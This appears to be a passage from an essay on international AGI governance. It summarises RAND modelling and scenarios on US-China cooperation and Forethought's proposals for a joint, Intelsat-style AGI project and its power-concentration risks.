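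Governments are more likely to accept limits if they believe that everyone would suffer from a disaster. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared and growing risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to a series of models of the AGI race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Such cooperation might be fragile. In "The Corked Bottle", one of RAND's eight scenarios, the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AGI after a serious AI accident, but both keep working on AGI in secret because inspections are patchy and neither trusts the other.

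A more ambitious idea is for governments to build AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* covers the case for and against this and includes a draft treaty. A Forethought podcast episode on the same work discusses a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation started in 1964 under American leadership. Members invested in a commercial network and shared its benefits. A similar AGI project could give America's partners a stake in the outcome and some say over it, which a purely national project would not.

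Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. If that project were international, the voting rules in its treaty would then work as a constitution. If votes depended on investment, as they did at Intelsat, a few rich countries could outvote most of humanity. If China stayed outside, the race would continue between two very large projects. Including China would remove the main rival, but also the last outside government strong enough to object if the project abused its power.
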